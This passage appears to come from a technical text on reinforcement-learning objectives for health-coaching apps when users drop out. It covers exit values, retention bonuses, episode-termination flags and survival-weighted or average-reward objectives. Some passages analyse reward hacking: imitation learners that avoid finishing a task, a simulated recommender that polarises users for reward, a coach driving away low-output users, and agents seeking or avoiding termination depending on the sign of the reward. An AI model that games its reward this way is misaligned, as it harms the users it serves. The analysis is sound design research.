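The restless bandits described so far have a fixed group of users and no end date, but in practice new users keep arriving and many programmes end on a known date. Mate, Biswas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, study streaming bandits, in which users arrive at different times and each has a fixed, known lifetime in the programme. They prove that the Whittle index is zero when no time remains, and lower with one step left than with more. They call this index decay, and it reflects the fact that a call near the end has little time to have an effect.

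Their simplest algorithm estimates the index from two quantities that are easy to compute. One is Δ, the amount by which a call raises the next step's expected outcome. The other is W, the index for a user who never leaves. With T steps remaining, the estimate is

min(TΔ, W)

If Δ is 0.1 and W is 0.6, the estimate stays at 0.6 until six steps remain, then falls to zero. In one simulation based on data from tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, this method took 0.47 seconds, while a more exact method took 107 seconds and did almost equally well. A fast algorithm that ignored end dates did much worse when lifetimes were short.

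An end date can favour likely leavers because it removes many of the future weeks that a likely stayer would otherwise lose by dropping out. If the programme has T more weeks after this one and γ is 1, ruling out dropout this week is worth 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, which is also the probability that the user would otherwise leave before reaching the final week. With ten weeks left, this is 0.18 for the likely stayer and 0.89 for the likely leaver. With 52 weeks left, it is 0.65 for the likely stayer and almost 1 for the likely leaver.

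The designer could instead treat a predicted departure as an end date. The likely stayer is expected to stay 49 more weeks after this one, and the likely leaver four. If the designer enters these numbers as fixed lifetimes, index decay lowers the likely leaver's priority. The system then does not account for any effect of a call on how long someone stays, and neither does the model with a fixed hazard.

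### Moving job seekers up the list

Attention from other people can also be scarce. Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, shows recruiters a ranked list of candidates. Recruiters can then send candidates invitations to talk, called scouts. The platform previously ranked candidates by the probability of a match, calculated as the probability that the recruiter sends a scout multiplied by the probability that the candidate replies. This ranking concentrated attention on candidates who were already doing well. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) found that candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while extra matches for successful candidates did little to retain them.

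They therefore raised the ranking scores of users who had received fewer than three recent scouts. In effect, this aimed for a minimum level of attention per user instead of the most matches overall. The boost applied only if the match already looked reasonably promising, and it shrank the more often a user appeared near the top of recruiters' lists.

The experiment ran for four weeks in November and December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. Roughly 20,900 users appeared to recruiters with the old ranking and 20,400 to recruiters with the new one. Ute and colleagues defined departed users as those who had logged in during the four weeks before the experiment but not during it. The odds of departure were 4.3% lower with the new ranking, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128). An effect of that size would lower a 20% chance of leaving to about 19.3%.

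The estimated reduction was larger among people with fewer than three previous scouts than among everyone else, as the designers had hoped, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Total matches were 5.4% higher with the new ranking, but this difference was not significant either. There was no sign that more companies left.

The experiment randomised recruiters, so many users appeared under both rankings, which may have hidden part of a real effect. Among users who appeared under only one, the odds were 5.2% lower, but this smaller sample gave a p-value of 0.223. It is also unclear whether more scouts would make people stay, because people losing interest in finding a job might keep a less active profile and so attract fewer scouts. Ute and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship behind their threshold is predictive and may not be causal, and that some users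 with better match scores lose attention under the new ranking.

### Paying people to stay

A programme could also spend a limited budget on incentives, such as bonuses or extra coaching. *Fair Incentives for Repeated Engagement* (Freund and Hssaine, 2022) models people who join a system, receive a reward each period, and then leave permanently with a probability that depends on their type and the size of the reward. In the model, a larger reward never makes anyone more likely to leave. The organisation's revenue depends on how many people are active, and it wants to maximise that revenue minus the cost of the rewards.

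Without fairness constraints, the organisation can benefit from learning who is easiest to retain. In one example, some people stay for a small reward and others only for a large one. The organisation offers everyone the small reward until enough people have stayed, then keeps rewarding them and gives newcomers nothing. Those who need the large reward always leave. A Whittle index policy can produce a similar pattern, because it directs calls to the people who respond most to each call.

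Freund and Hssaine impose two constraints. Everyone active in the same period must face the same distribution of rewards. Each type must also receive approximately the same distribution of rewards on average over time. The second constraint matters because equal treatment in every period can still produce unequal treatment overall.

Freund and Hssaine illustrate the problem with a schedule that alternates between rewarding everyone and rewarding no one. One type of person never leaves after a reward and has a 10% chance of leaving without one. The other has a 50% chance of leaving after a reward and always leaves without one. New people of both types join each period. In the long run, the loyal type receives the reward in about 49% of its active periods and the other type in 40%, although the organisation treats everyone the same in any given period. Freund and Hssaine state that this schedule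 earns more than any constant one, but with their numbers, paying nothing earns more. This doesn't affect the difference in how often the two types are rewarded.

Under both constraints, offering the same lottery in every period is provably the best policy in a simplified model without random variation, and close to the best in a large random system. The lottery never needs more than two reward sizes. The cost of fairness, measured as the ratio of the best unconstrained profit to the best fair profit, provably has no upper limit. But the proof works by subtracting a fixed amount from revenue until the fair profit is zero, so it is weak evidence about the typical cost.

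These constraints equalise rewards per active period, but total rewards per person can still differ widely. A coaching programme that gives every active user a 10% chance of a call each week satisfies both constraints. Over their whole time in the programme, likely stayers receive an average of five calls and likely leavers receive half a call. If the programme instead gave everyone a single call in the first week, likely leavers would receive ten times as many calls per active week as likely stayers.

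## Setting the value of what happens after a user leaves

Every calculation so far has counted a user's outcomes only until departure, so the exit value (the value the objective assigns to everything afterwards) has been zero. When a coach chooses between actions, using a zero exit value means assuming that coaching has no benefit after users leave, and that users who leave achieve nothing afterwards. Both assumptions affect whom the coach helps and how.

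### The Bellman equation with an exit value

Let G(s) be the expected value of what a user does after leaving in state s. The value of an action then becomes

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ(1 − h(s, a))V(s′) + γh(s, a)G(s′)]

where s′ is the user's state at the end of the week, whether they stay or leave.

The choice between a quick prompt and motivation-building shows how much the last term can matter. Benefits after departure could continue for years, so with γ at 1 the calculation needs an end date, here week 26. Building in week 1 adds 0.15 units in each of the next 25 weeks that the user is active. The likely leaver can expect to be active for about 4 of those weeks and gone for the other 21. If a share p of the benefit persists after departure, building is worth

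0.15 × (3.98 + 21.02p)

| Share of benefit that persists | Likely stayer | Likely leaver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 0.60 |
| 13% | 3.02 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 3.33 | 2.17 |
| All | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The prompt is worth 1 unit to either user, so building is the better choice for the likely leaver once about 13% of its benefit persists after departure. If all of it persists, building is worth the same to both users, because dropout no longer discounts it. If the benefit instead shrank by 10% a week after departure, building would still be worth 1.78 units to the likely leaver.

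The exit value also changes how much it matters to keep someone, because a departure loses V − G rather than V. If people who leave continue to exercise on their own at 0.6 units a week, each extra week in the programme adds only 0.4 units instead of 1. With γ at 1 and no end date, the loss is then 2 units instead of 5 for a likely leaver, and 20 instead of 50 for a likely stayer. Setting the exit value to zero therefore undervalues lasting benefits and overvalues retention.

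### Whether benefits outlast the programme

*Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 17 randomised trials with 8,990 adults. It measured effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The effect on physical activity was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.281) when the programmes ended and 0.13 (−0.010 to 0.260) at the longest follow-up.

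Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than 90% of the benefit persists, far above the 13% needed to justify building motivation. But the interval at follow-up includes zero, and the two averages come from partly different sets of trials. Zeng and colleagues found no clear fading over time, although one of their estimates was a loss of 0.01 a month, which would eliminate the effect in 14 months. They rated the follow-up evidence as low certainty. Many participants may also have kept access to the app or website after the programme ended. In addition, someone who quits in week 3 has received less coaching than the trial intended.

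Studies of people who stop using an app are less encouraging. *Functions of Smartphone Apps and Wearable Devices Promoting Physical Activity* followed Japanese-speaking adults for six months. Among 1,899 who stopped using their activity apps or wearables, the share below the recommended activity level rose from 42% to 51%. In *Adherence to and Engagement With an mHealth Physical Activity Intervention*, a small trial after mild stroke, 19 of 42 participants maintained their activity between the 6- and 12-month follow-ups. Those who kept using the app heavily had about five times the odds of maintaining their activity, but the confidence interval was wide (1.02 to 25.5). In both studies, people may have stopped using the app or wearable because they had already become less active.

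In the Japanese data, almost half of the people who stopped using the apps met the recommended activity level at follow-up, so a zero exit value can't be taken to mean that people are inactive after they leave. The data don't show how much of that activity came from the apps. A designer needs to know the total activity after departure to work out what retention is worth, and how much of it coaching caused to decide whether to build motivation.

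### Leaving because the coaching worked

Some people leave because they no longer need the app. Suchý, Scott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 users in Czechia for *How People Integrate Mental Health Apps Into Everyday Self-Care*. Some had learned techniques from an app and now used them without it, which the researchers call independence. Others used apps only during difficult periods. The interviews can't show how common successful departure is, because 21 of the 31 had used their app for more than a year and the study excluded anyone with less than two weeks' use.

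*Barriers to and Facilitators for Using Nutrition Apps*, a systematic review, found four publications in which people stopped because they had reached a goal or formed a habit, one in which people gave up on the goal, and seven that reported declining motivation. In *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps*, 32 young people explained why they had stopped using a diet or fitness app. Many were too busy or had lost motivation, and some had met their goal. Two women stopped because of an eating disorder, and one of them called the app "toxic". Leaving was probably better for her than staying, so a coach that kept her would probably have done harm.

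A single exit value for everyone would hide these differences. Let h₁ be the probability that a user leaves in frustration and h₂ the probability that a user leaves because the habit now sustains itself. With γ at 1,

V(s) = E[R + (1 − h₁ − h₂)V(s′) + h₁G₁(s′) + h₂G₂(s′)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the values of the two kinds of exit. Consider a session that teaches someone to plan exercise without the app, after which they leave at the end of week 1 and continue to produce 1 unit a week. Over the remaining 25 weeks, that exit is worth 25 units. Without the session, and if other leavers stop exercising altogether, the likely stayer produces 19.4 units over the same period and the likely leaver 4.0. The session is better for both users. A coach with a zero exit value would count the 25 units as nothing and never offer it.

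Estimating G requires data from people who have left. HeartSteps participants wear a Fitbit, which could, with their consent, keep recording their steps after they delete the coaching app. Other programmes could survey a random sample of leavers and ask why they left. If successful people are more likely to reply, the estimate of G will be too high. Randomising the coaching before departure would show how much of the later activity the coaching caused.

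Until such data exist, a designer can train the policy with several plausible exit values. If the policy coaches likely leavers differently at 0% and 50% persistence, as it does here, the exit value deserves as much attention as the discount factor.

### Why the zero point of the reward matters

Without dropout, a designer can add the same constant to every reward and leave the best policy unchanged, since every policy collects the constant equally often. With dropout, a policy that keeps users longer collects it more often. Adding c to every active week raises a user's value by

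c × expected number of active weeks = c/(1 − γ(1 − h))

With γ at 1, adding a constant 0.1 to the reward at each step raises the expected return by 5 units for the user likely to stay and by 0.5 for the user likely to leave. The constant therefore acts as a retention bonus, even if the designer didn't intend one.

When γ is below 1, adding a constant c to the reward in every active week ranks policies exactly as an exit value of −c/(1 − γ) would. The two objectives differ by the discounted total of c in every week forever, which is the same for every policy. With a weekly γ of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 a week has the same effect as a penalty of 10 units for each departure.

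A designer can change the constant by accident. The HeartSteps reward is the natural logarithm of a step count, so 300 steps give a reward of 5.7 if the count is in steps and −1.2 if it is in thousands of steps. The change of units subtracts 6.9 from every reward. That makes no difference while simulated users never leave, but in a model with dropout it would give the algorithm a reason to lose users instead of keeping them.

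The same reversal occurs if the reward is progress minus a target. If the target is 1.5 units a week and the user produces 1, every active week scores −0.5. The likely stayer is worth −25 units and the likely leaver −2.5. Driving the likely stayer away at the end of the first week would raise that user's total from −25 to −0.5, even though the user was making progress every week.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to end the interaction, provided another action offers some reward. If all rewards are negative, it chooses such an action whenever one is available.

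Ordinary learning programs show the same behaviour. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) trained programs to balance a simulated double pendulum, adding a constant to make either all rewards positive or all rewards negative. When the value after termination was zero, one algorithm scored 8,662 on average with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. Kobayashi proposes setting that value deliberately low, which raised the score with negative rewards to 8,132. This suits a robot that should not fall over, but in a coaching programme it would penalise every departure, including those of people who left because they had succeeded.

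Asking people to judge the coaching may not determine the constant either. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines a common method in which people compare two short segments of behaviour and an algorithm infers the rewards behind their choices. If the algorithm assumes that people prefer the segment with the larger total reward, a constant added to every step cancels out between segments of equal length. Comparing one month of coaching with another would therefore not show whether an additional month is good for the user.

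### What a retention bonus encourages

A retention bonus changes decisions only when the coach's actions affect how long people stay, and some of those changes may be bad for users. If neither a prompt nor motivation-building affects dropout, the coach receives the same bonus either way, so the bonus doesn't fix its neglect of likely leavers.

For example, a feature that rewards people for opening the app every day might cut a likely leaver's hazard from 20% to 10% but reduce the weekly outcome from 1 unit to 0.45, because some users open the app instead of exercising. The expected total falls from 5 units to 4.5, so a coach without a bonus would reject the feature. A coach with any bonus above 0.1 per active week would choose it. With a bonus of 0.2, for instance, the feature scores 6.5 and ordinary coaching scores 6.

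Programs that learn by imitating an expert can learn to avoid finishing a task, which is a simulated analogue of a coach that never lets anyone finish. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) analyse a method that rewards a program for resembling the expert. One common version of this reward can't be negative, so it acts as a bonus for every step before the end. In their small example, the expert reaches the goal in two moves for a return of about 0.77, while a program that goes back once and repeats a move before finishing gets about 1.06. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that with positive rewards, programs failed to learn the task in every environment tested and always continued until time ran out. With negative rewards, they did better where an episode could end only by completing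 the task, but in an environment with other possible endings they sometimes stopped early without succeeding.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem by learning a reward for the absorbing state from the expert's behaviour instead of fixing it at zero. A coach could similarly estimate an exit value from data on people who have left.

There is much less evidence that a retention bonus would make a coach foster dependence or manipulate people. Suchý and colleagues describe a pattern of reliance in which people kept using an app that helped too little and occasionally delayed seeking other help, but their interviews don't show that the apps had learned to cause this. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple learning algorithm made users' political views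 more extreme because this increased its reward. The simulation assumed that exposure to opposing views polarises people, and Sparr doesn't claim that deployed systems behave this way. The incentive follows from the mathematics, but how far a real coach could act on it depends on what messages it can send and how people respond.

A designer can encourage intermediate progress without paying for retention. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues about extra rewards of the form

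γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, is a score for each state, such as an estimate of how strong the user's exercise habit is. In the discounted sum, each week's Φ(s′) cancels against the next week's Φ(s). If Φ is zero in the exit state, only −Φ(s₁) remains, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change.

With γ at 1, a coach might receive 2 extra units of reward when a new user forms a habit, then lose 2 when that user leaves, so the two cancel. If the program omits the deduction, the extra reward remains and can change the policy. The deduction does not represent harm to the user, so G should still include the value of the lasting habit.

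### Terminated and truncated episodes

The exit value in a working program often depends on a single flag. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms have a critic, which estimates the value of each state. When a record ends, the flag determines whether the critic's learning target still includes a value for the next state.

Gymnasium, a widely used software library for reinforcement-learning tasks, has two flags for this purpose. According to the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, "terminated" means that the task itself has reached an end, and "truncated" means that something outside the task stopped the record, such as a time limit on training. The documentation gives the target as

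reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(next state)

where "terminated" is 1 or 0. A terminated record gets no future value, while a truncated one gets the critic's estimate, as if the user had stayed.

Older versions of the library used a single flag, "done", for both cases, and many programmers treated every ending as a termination. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on a popular algorithm handled the two cases correctly.

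With a weekly γ of 0.95, different ways of coding departures give very different values in the running example. The middle row is based on the assumption that people who leave keep producing 0.5 units a week on their own, which gives an exit value of 0.5/0.05, or 10.

| How the program codes a departure | Exit value | Likely stayer's value | Likely leaver's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminated | 0 | 14.5 | 4.2 |
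| Terminated, with an estimated exit value | 10 | 17.2 | 12.1 |
| Truncated | Same as for an active user | 20 | 20 |

Truncation removes the implicit discount, so both users have the same value and the coach builds motivation for both. But it also removes the coach's reason to keep anyone, because the value lost when a user leaves, V − G, is zero. A message that added 0.01 units this week and drove everyone away would look worth sending. With γ at 1, the target becomes 1 + V in every week, and the critic's estimate grows without limit.

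The program can use an estimated exit value by adding γG(s′) to the user's final reward and marking the departure as terminated. This still counts what is lost when a user leaves, without assuming that all benefits stop. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a simple check for errors in how a program handles endings, using two three-state tasks. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the program should continue as long as possible in the first and end early in the second.

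### When the study ends before the user leaves

A user who is still active when a 12-week trial stops recording has not dropped out, so if the programme will continue, the right flag is "truncated". Marking these users as "terminated" repeats the mistake of counting censored users as departures, this time in the learning program.

The error mainly affects likely stayers. In a six-week trial, a likely stayer is active for 5.7 weeks on average, and every record ends by week six. A program that marks every ending as terminated and ignores the week number would calculate a weekly hazard of 17.5% instead of 2%. This is above the 13% threshold for motivation-building (with no exit value), so the coach would send prompts even to likely stayers. In a 12-week trial, a likely stayer's apparent hazard would be 9.3%. A likely leaver's would be only 21.5%, because most of these users drop out before the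 trial ends.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) tested the correction by training a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps and using the critic's estimate of future reward whenever time ran out. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. They note that the correction is valid for any early stop that the task itself did not cause. A user's decision to delete the app is part of the task, so the correction doesn't apply to dropout.

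Some coaching programmes end on a fixed date, so their last week is a termination. Pardo and colleagues show that the state must then include the time remaining. In their simplest example, an agent can wait and receive no reward, or jump and receive a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't tell how much time is left will never learn it.

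When the hopping robot was given the time remaining, it learned to dive forward just before the limit, gaining distance and then falling. A coach whose reward stops in week 26 similarly has an incentive to push users hard in the final week, and none to build their motivation. The remedy is to assign an exit value to users who complete the programme, as well as to those who drop out. If half of the benefit lasted for another 26 weeks, a motivation-building session in week 26 would be worth 1.95 units, compared with 1 for a prompt.

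## Choosing among total, survival-weighted and undiscounted objectives

An exit value corrects the total-outcome objective for what happens after a user leaves. A designer can also change how the objective counts the weeks before the user leaves. Some alternative objectives remove the implicit discount, but several of them also remove the coach's incentive to retain users.

Two decisions from the running example show how the objectives differ. The first is the choice in week 1 between a quick prompt, worth 1 unit, and motivation-building, worth 0.15 units in every later active week. The second is whether to put the likely stayer under pressure, a more demanding style of coaching. Pressure raises the weekly outcome from 1 unit to 1.1, but it also raises the dropout hazard from 2% to 10%. The expected stay then falls from 50 weeks to 10, and the expected total falls from 50 units to 11.

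The figures for both decisions are calculated from the example's assumed hazards, not taken from a study. Weeks after departure count as zero unless otherwise stated.

### Total outcome with no explicit discount

With γ at 1, the total-outcome objective is

E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N]

where N is the user's last active week. It rewards both higher weekly outcomes and longer stays. The coach builds motivation for the likely stayer (7.35 units against 1), sends the likely leaver a prompt (1 unit against 0.60) and rejects pressure.

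This objective has no explicit discount factor, but dropout still reduces the weight it gives to later weeks. The coach therefore withholds slow-acting help from people it predicts will drop out, even if the benefit would have lasted after they left.

There is still a good argument for starting from this objective. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) criticises discounting in tasks that never end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. For tasks that come in separate episodes, it calls the sum of rewards the natural objective. One user's time in a programme is such an episode.

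Two policies can earn the same total outcome even though one earns it sooner, as an example from Dewanto and Gallagher shows. To break such ties in favour of earlier progress, a designer can set γ slightly below 1. A policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal. In the running example, the threshold is a weekly γ of 0.89, above which building remains the better choice for the likely stayer. In a real programme this threshold is hard to find, as Naik and colleagues point out, because it depends on how long actions take to show their effects.

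### Writing out the survival weights

The survival-weighted objective multiplies each week's outcome by the survival probability:

Σₜ Sₜ × E[Rₜ | active in week t]

where Sₜ is the probability that the user is still active in week t under the policy in question. Each term equals the expected outcome with a zero for anyone who has left, so the sum equals the total outcome. This holds even when people leave after bad weeks or because of the coaching, provided that the average covers only those still active. The coach has the same incentives as before and makes the same choices.

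The longer formula is useful for an audit because it separates the designer's decision from the users' behaviour. If γ is 0.95 a week, the explicit discount reduces every user's weight to 0.63 by week 10. Dropout reduces it further, to 0.53 for the likely stayer and 0.08 for the likely leaver. A learned value function combines the two factors. When they are listed separately, an auditor can ask the designer to justify the discount and can check the dropout factor against retention records.

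If the records already contain zeros for people who have left, applying the survival weights would count dropout twice and cut the likely leaver's value from 5 units to 2.8.

It is a more serious mistake to estimate the survival curve once, from old records, and keep it fixed while the policy learns. The coach then gets no credit for retention. As with a fixed-hazard model, it sends the likely leaver a prompt even when building motivation would halve the later hazard. For the likely stayer, the objective leaves out the damage from pressure, so pressure scores 1.1 × 50 = 55 units against 50 for ordinary coaching.

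Re-estimating the curve after each round of training doesn't solve this. Once pressure has raised the hazard to 10%, the updated weights add up to 10 weeks instead of 50. Pressure then scores 11 and ordinary coaching scores 10, so the coach keeps using pressure. The comparison is wrong because it scores both policies with the same survival curve, when it should score each with the curve that policy would produce.

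Frozen weights may be reasonable if none of the coach's actions affect dropout, or if the designer wants a coach with no incentive to keep people. In the second case, someone has to monitor the dropout rate separately.

### Inverse-survival weighting

The inverse-survival-weighted objective divides each observed outcome by the probability that the user would still be there to produce it. Over a programme of T weeks, it is

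Σₜ E[1{N ≥ t} Rₜ / Sₜ], for t = 1, …, T

where the switch 1{N ≥ t} is 1 for active users and 0 for everyone else. If a quarter of similar users remain, each of them counts four times, once for themselves and three times for those who have gone. The result estimates what would have happened had nobody left. The sum needs an end date because nothing shrinks the later weeks.

Here Sₜ must be calculated from each user's own history, as the product of (1 − h) over the states and actions so far. A single curve for all users would give the wrong answer. If equal numbers of the two types of user start, likely stayers make up 99.4% of those still active in week 26, and applying the same weight to everyone would leave that mix unchanged.

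With accurate individual weights, the likely leaver's hazard no longer matters, and the coach builds motivation for both users. Over 26 weeks, building motivation in week 1 is worth 3.75 units to each user, compared with 1 for the prompt. Building would be worth the same 3.75 units if all of its benefit lasted after departure.

Survival weighting also cancels the effect of the extra departures that pressure causes. Over 26 weeks, pressure scores 28.6 units and ordinary coaching 26. But pressure reduces the true total over the same period from 20.4 units to 10.3, and from 50 to 11 when there is no end date. Dividing by the survival probability corrects the neglect of people likely to leave by removing every consequence of leaving from the score.

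The objective describes a hypothetical world that no coach can create. *Deep Bayesian Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes with a Long Follow-up Time* (2021) treats remaining under observation as part of the treatment. In coaching, the estimated value would therefore apply to a coaching plan combined with a guarantee that nobody leaves.

The idea makes more sense in medical studies, because patients who miss a follow-up appointment still have a state of health, which the researchers merely fail to record. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) uses inverse weights to correct for such losses. The correction for treatment stops when the prescribed treatment stops, while the correction for lost patients continues until the researchers measure the outcome. A team could use the same approach to estimate the effect of one week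 of motivation-building on everyone half a year later, provided that the people it lost would have had similar outcomes to comparable people it could still observe.

For studies in which some patients die before the outcome is measured, *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) instead considers only always-survivors, the people who would live whichever treatment they received. For a coach, these would be the people who would stay to the end whatever it did. This avoids imagining that leavers stayed, but at most 0.4% of likely leavers are active in week 26, so the objective would ignore almost all of them.

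### Removing the implicit discount by accident

A program can adopt the inverse-survival objective without applying any weights. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study how to estimate the value a policy would have if no records ended early. They prove that when the recorded information fully explains who drops out, an algorithm that omits the missing steps already converges to that value.

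A coaching team that discards each leaver's incomplete final week may believe it is maximising total outcome when its algorithm is planning for users who never leave. The algorithm uses the Bellman equation, which links one week to the next. It learns each link from the users who stayed, then joins the links into a full-length programme. If dropout depends only on a user's state and the action received, those who stayed are a fair sample of what would have followed for everyone in that state who received that action.

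Weights are needed when dropout depends on something missing from the records. Someone might have a bad week, delete the app and never log that week, so the records make people's weeks look better than they were. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each recorded step by the probability of staying through that one step. For a likely leaver, whose probability of staying is 0.8 per week, the weight would be 1.25. But the cumulative weight in week 26 would be 265, which would let a handful of people dominate the result.

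Wang and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with ten steps each, in which people were more likely to leave after a high reward. Omitting the missing steps underestimated the policy's value by 0.61 on average, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time. Weighting reduced the average error to about 0.02 and raised coverage to 94%. The correction needs an extra variable that is related to the missing outcome but has no direct effect on dropout, and in the simulation Wang and colleagues knew which variable to use. The data alone can't show whether a team needs the correction.

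They also object to handling dropout by subtracting a penalty from the reward, because the size of the penalty can change the result substantially. This objection is fair when the goal is to estimate what a full set of records would have shown. But if a coach can cause departures, its objective still needs to count them as a loss. The total-outcome objective does this without a separate penalty, because each departure removes the outcomes that the user would have produced from the total.

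### Average reward when departure is permanent

Researchers who dislike discounting often maximise average reward instead:

lim (1/T) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T], as T grows without limit

The undiscounted objective is the average weekly outcome over the very long run, so a week next year counts as much as this one. Liao, Klasnja and Murphy (2019), in *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health*, choose it for HeartSteps because they aimed to improve activity over a whole year. They argue that distant rewards matter as much as near ones, especially since people may get used to the suggestions or tire of them. Even with γ at 0.99 per decision, the hundredth reward counts only 0.37 times as much as the first, and at five decisions a day it comes on day 20.

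If departure is permanent, however, the long-run average reward is zero for every policy, so prompts, motivation-building and pressure all tie. The likely stayer's 50 units average 0.05 a week over 1,000 weeks and 0.005 over 10,000, and the average for the likely leaver's 5 units also shrinks towards zero. Dewanto and Gallagher note this for any model with a zero-reward absorbing state. They also describe a standard way to break such ties, by comparing the rewards that policies collect before they settle into their long-run behaviour. Here those rewards add up to the total reward, so a designer who starts from average reward and breaks ties this way ends up maximizing total outcome.

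Liao and colleagues avoid an average reward of zero because their model has no departure state. They used data from the first, 42-day HeartSteps trial to estimate how three policies would perform in long-term use. The estimated average reward, measured in log steps, was 3.155 when the app sent suggestions only at home or work and 2.962 when it sent nothing. They translate the difference into about 55 extra steps per half hour, but its 95% confidence interval (−0.016 to 0.402) just includes zero. Sending a suggestion whenever the user was available scored 3.127, so there was no sign that restricting suggestions to home or work helped.

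The analysis used 37 of 44 participants, excluding three who had technical problems and four who dropped out early. If a programme lost 4 of every 41 people every six weeks, about 41% would remain after a year. The estimates therefore describe a year of walking among people who keep the app, which is close to the target of inverse-survival weighting. In their discussion, Liao and colleagues suggest that future work could instead use the total-outcome objective, the expected total reward until the user reaches an absorbing state, which they liken to disengaging from the app.

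In the later *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2020) move from evaluating policies to searching for the one with the highest average reward. They assume that a user can get from any state to any other under every policy they consider. Permanent departure breaks this assumption. The method would suit a programme in which people take breaks and come back, if the state recorded those breaks.

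### When newcomers fill empty places

Average reward becomes meaningful again if someone new takes each leaver's place. Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, models repeated episodes as one endless loop, in which the end of one episode starts the next. He proves that the long-run average equals the expected total per episode divided by the expected length of an episode. For a coaching place, this is

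average = E[outcome per user] / E[weeks per user]

When all episodes have the same length, dividing total reward by that length doesn't change how policies rank. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses this fact to treat episodic tasks as a special case of average reward. With dropout, episode length depends on the coaching, so a policy can raise its reward per step by causing people to drop out sooner.

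Prompts and motivation-building don't affect the length of stay in the basic example, so the coach chooses between them as it would to maximize total outcome. It builds motivation for the likely stayer, which yields 1.147 units per occupied week, compared with 1.02 for a prompt. It sends the likely leaver a prompt, which yields 1.2 units per occupied week, compared with 1.12 for building motivation. But pressure now looks attractive, because it raises the yield of every occupied week from 1 unit to 1.1.

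Whether that is a mistake depends on how people join. Suppose one likely stayer joins an app every week, however many others are using it. In the long run, ordinary coaching gives 50 active users and 50 units a week, while pressure gives 10 active users and 11 units a week. In an open programme like this, weekly output is the number of people who join each week times each person's total outcome, so total outcome is the right objective. Suppose instead that a clinic has 50 places and a long waiting list. Ordinary coaching again produces 50 units a week, but pressure produces 55 and lets in five new people each week instead of one. Some clinics might accept this, even though each person gets 11 units instead of 50.

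Vacancies can reverse the choice. If each departure leaves the place empty for d weeks, the weekly average is 50/(50 + d) with ordinary coaching and 11/(10 + d) under pressure, so ordinary coaching is better once d exceeds about 1.3. A clinic that leaves out the time it takes to recruit and enrol a replacement will therefore overestimate the benefit of turnover.

The ratio also rises when the coach loses people who produce little. Suppose every newcomer has a weekly hazard of 2%, but half produce 1 unit a week and half produce 0.5. If the coach serves them all, each place yields 0.75 units a week. If it drives away the less productive half at the end of their first week, each place yields 0.99 units a week, but the average total per newcomer falls from 37.5 units to 25.3. People who are ill or new to exercise could easily be the ones who produce little at first.

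This incentive also arises without a waiting list. A team that judges its coach by the average outcome per active user is using the same ratio, which will rise when struggling users give up.

### Outcomes measured on a fixed date

Another way to avoid discounting is to choose a date, measure everyone who enrolled and ignore whether they still use the app. For a measurement Y in week 26, the objective is

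E[Y₂₆], averaged over everyone who started

Researchers measure a distal outcome at the end of a study and a proximal outcome soon after each message. An objective based on a distal outcome rewards effects that last until the final measurement. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026) argue for such objectives in mobile health in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*. Whether someone is using drugs after six months often matters more than whether they use them the next day, and there is little evidence to guide the choice of a discount factor to connect the two.

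Wolf and colleagues' motivating example is a ten-day trial with people trying to quit smoking. Up to six times a day, the app randomly sent nothing, suggested an easy coping strategy or suggested a more demanding one. Their method considers policies that send a message with a probability depending on the current state, and looks for the one with the best average final outcome. Their data include that outcome for every participant. To use an objective this simple, a coaching team would have to track down people who had deleted the app and record their outcomes.

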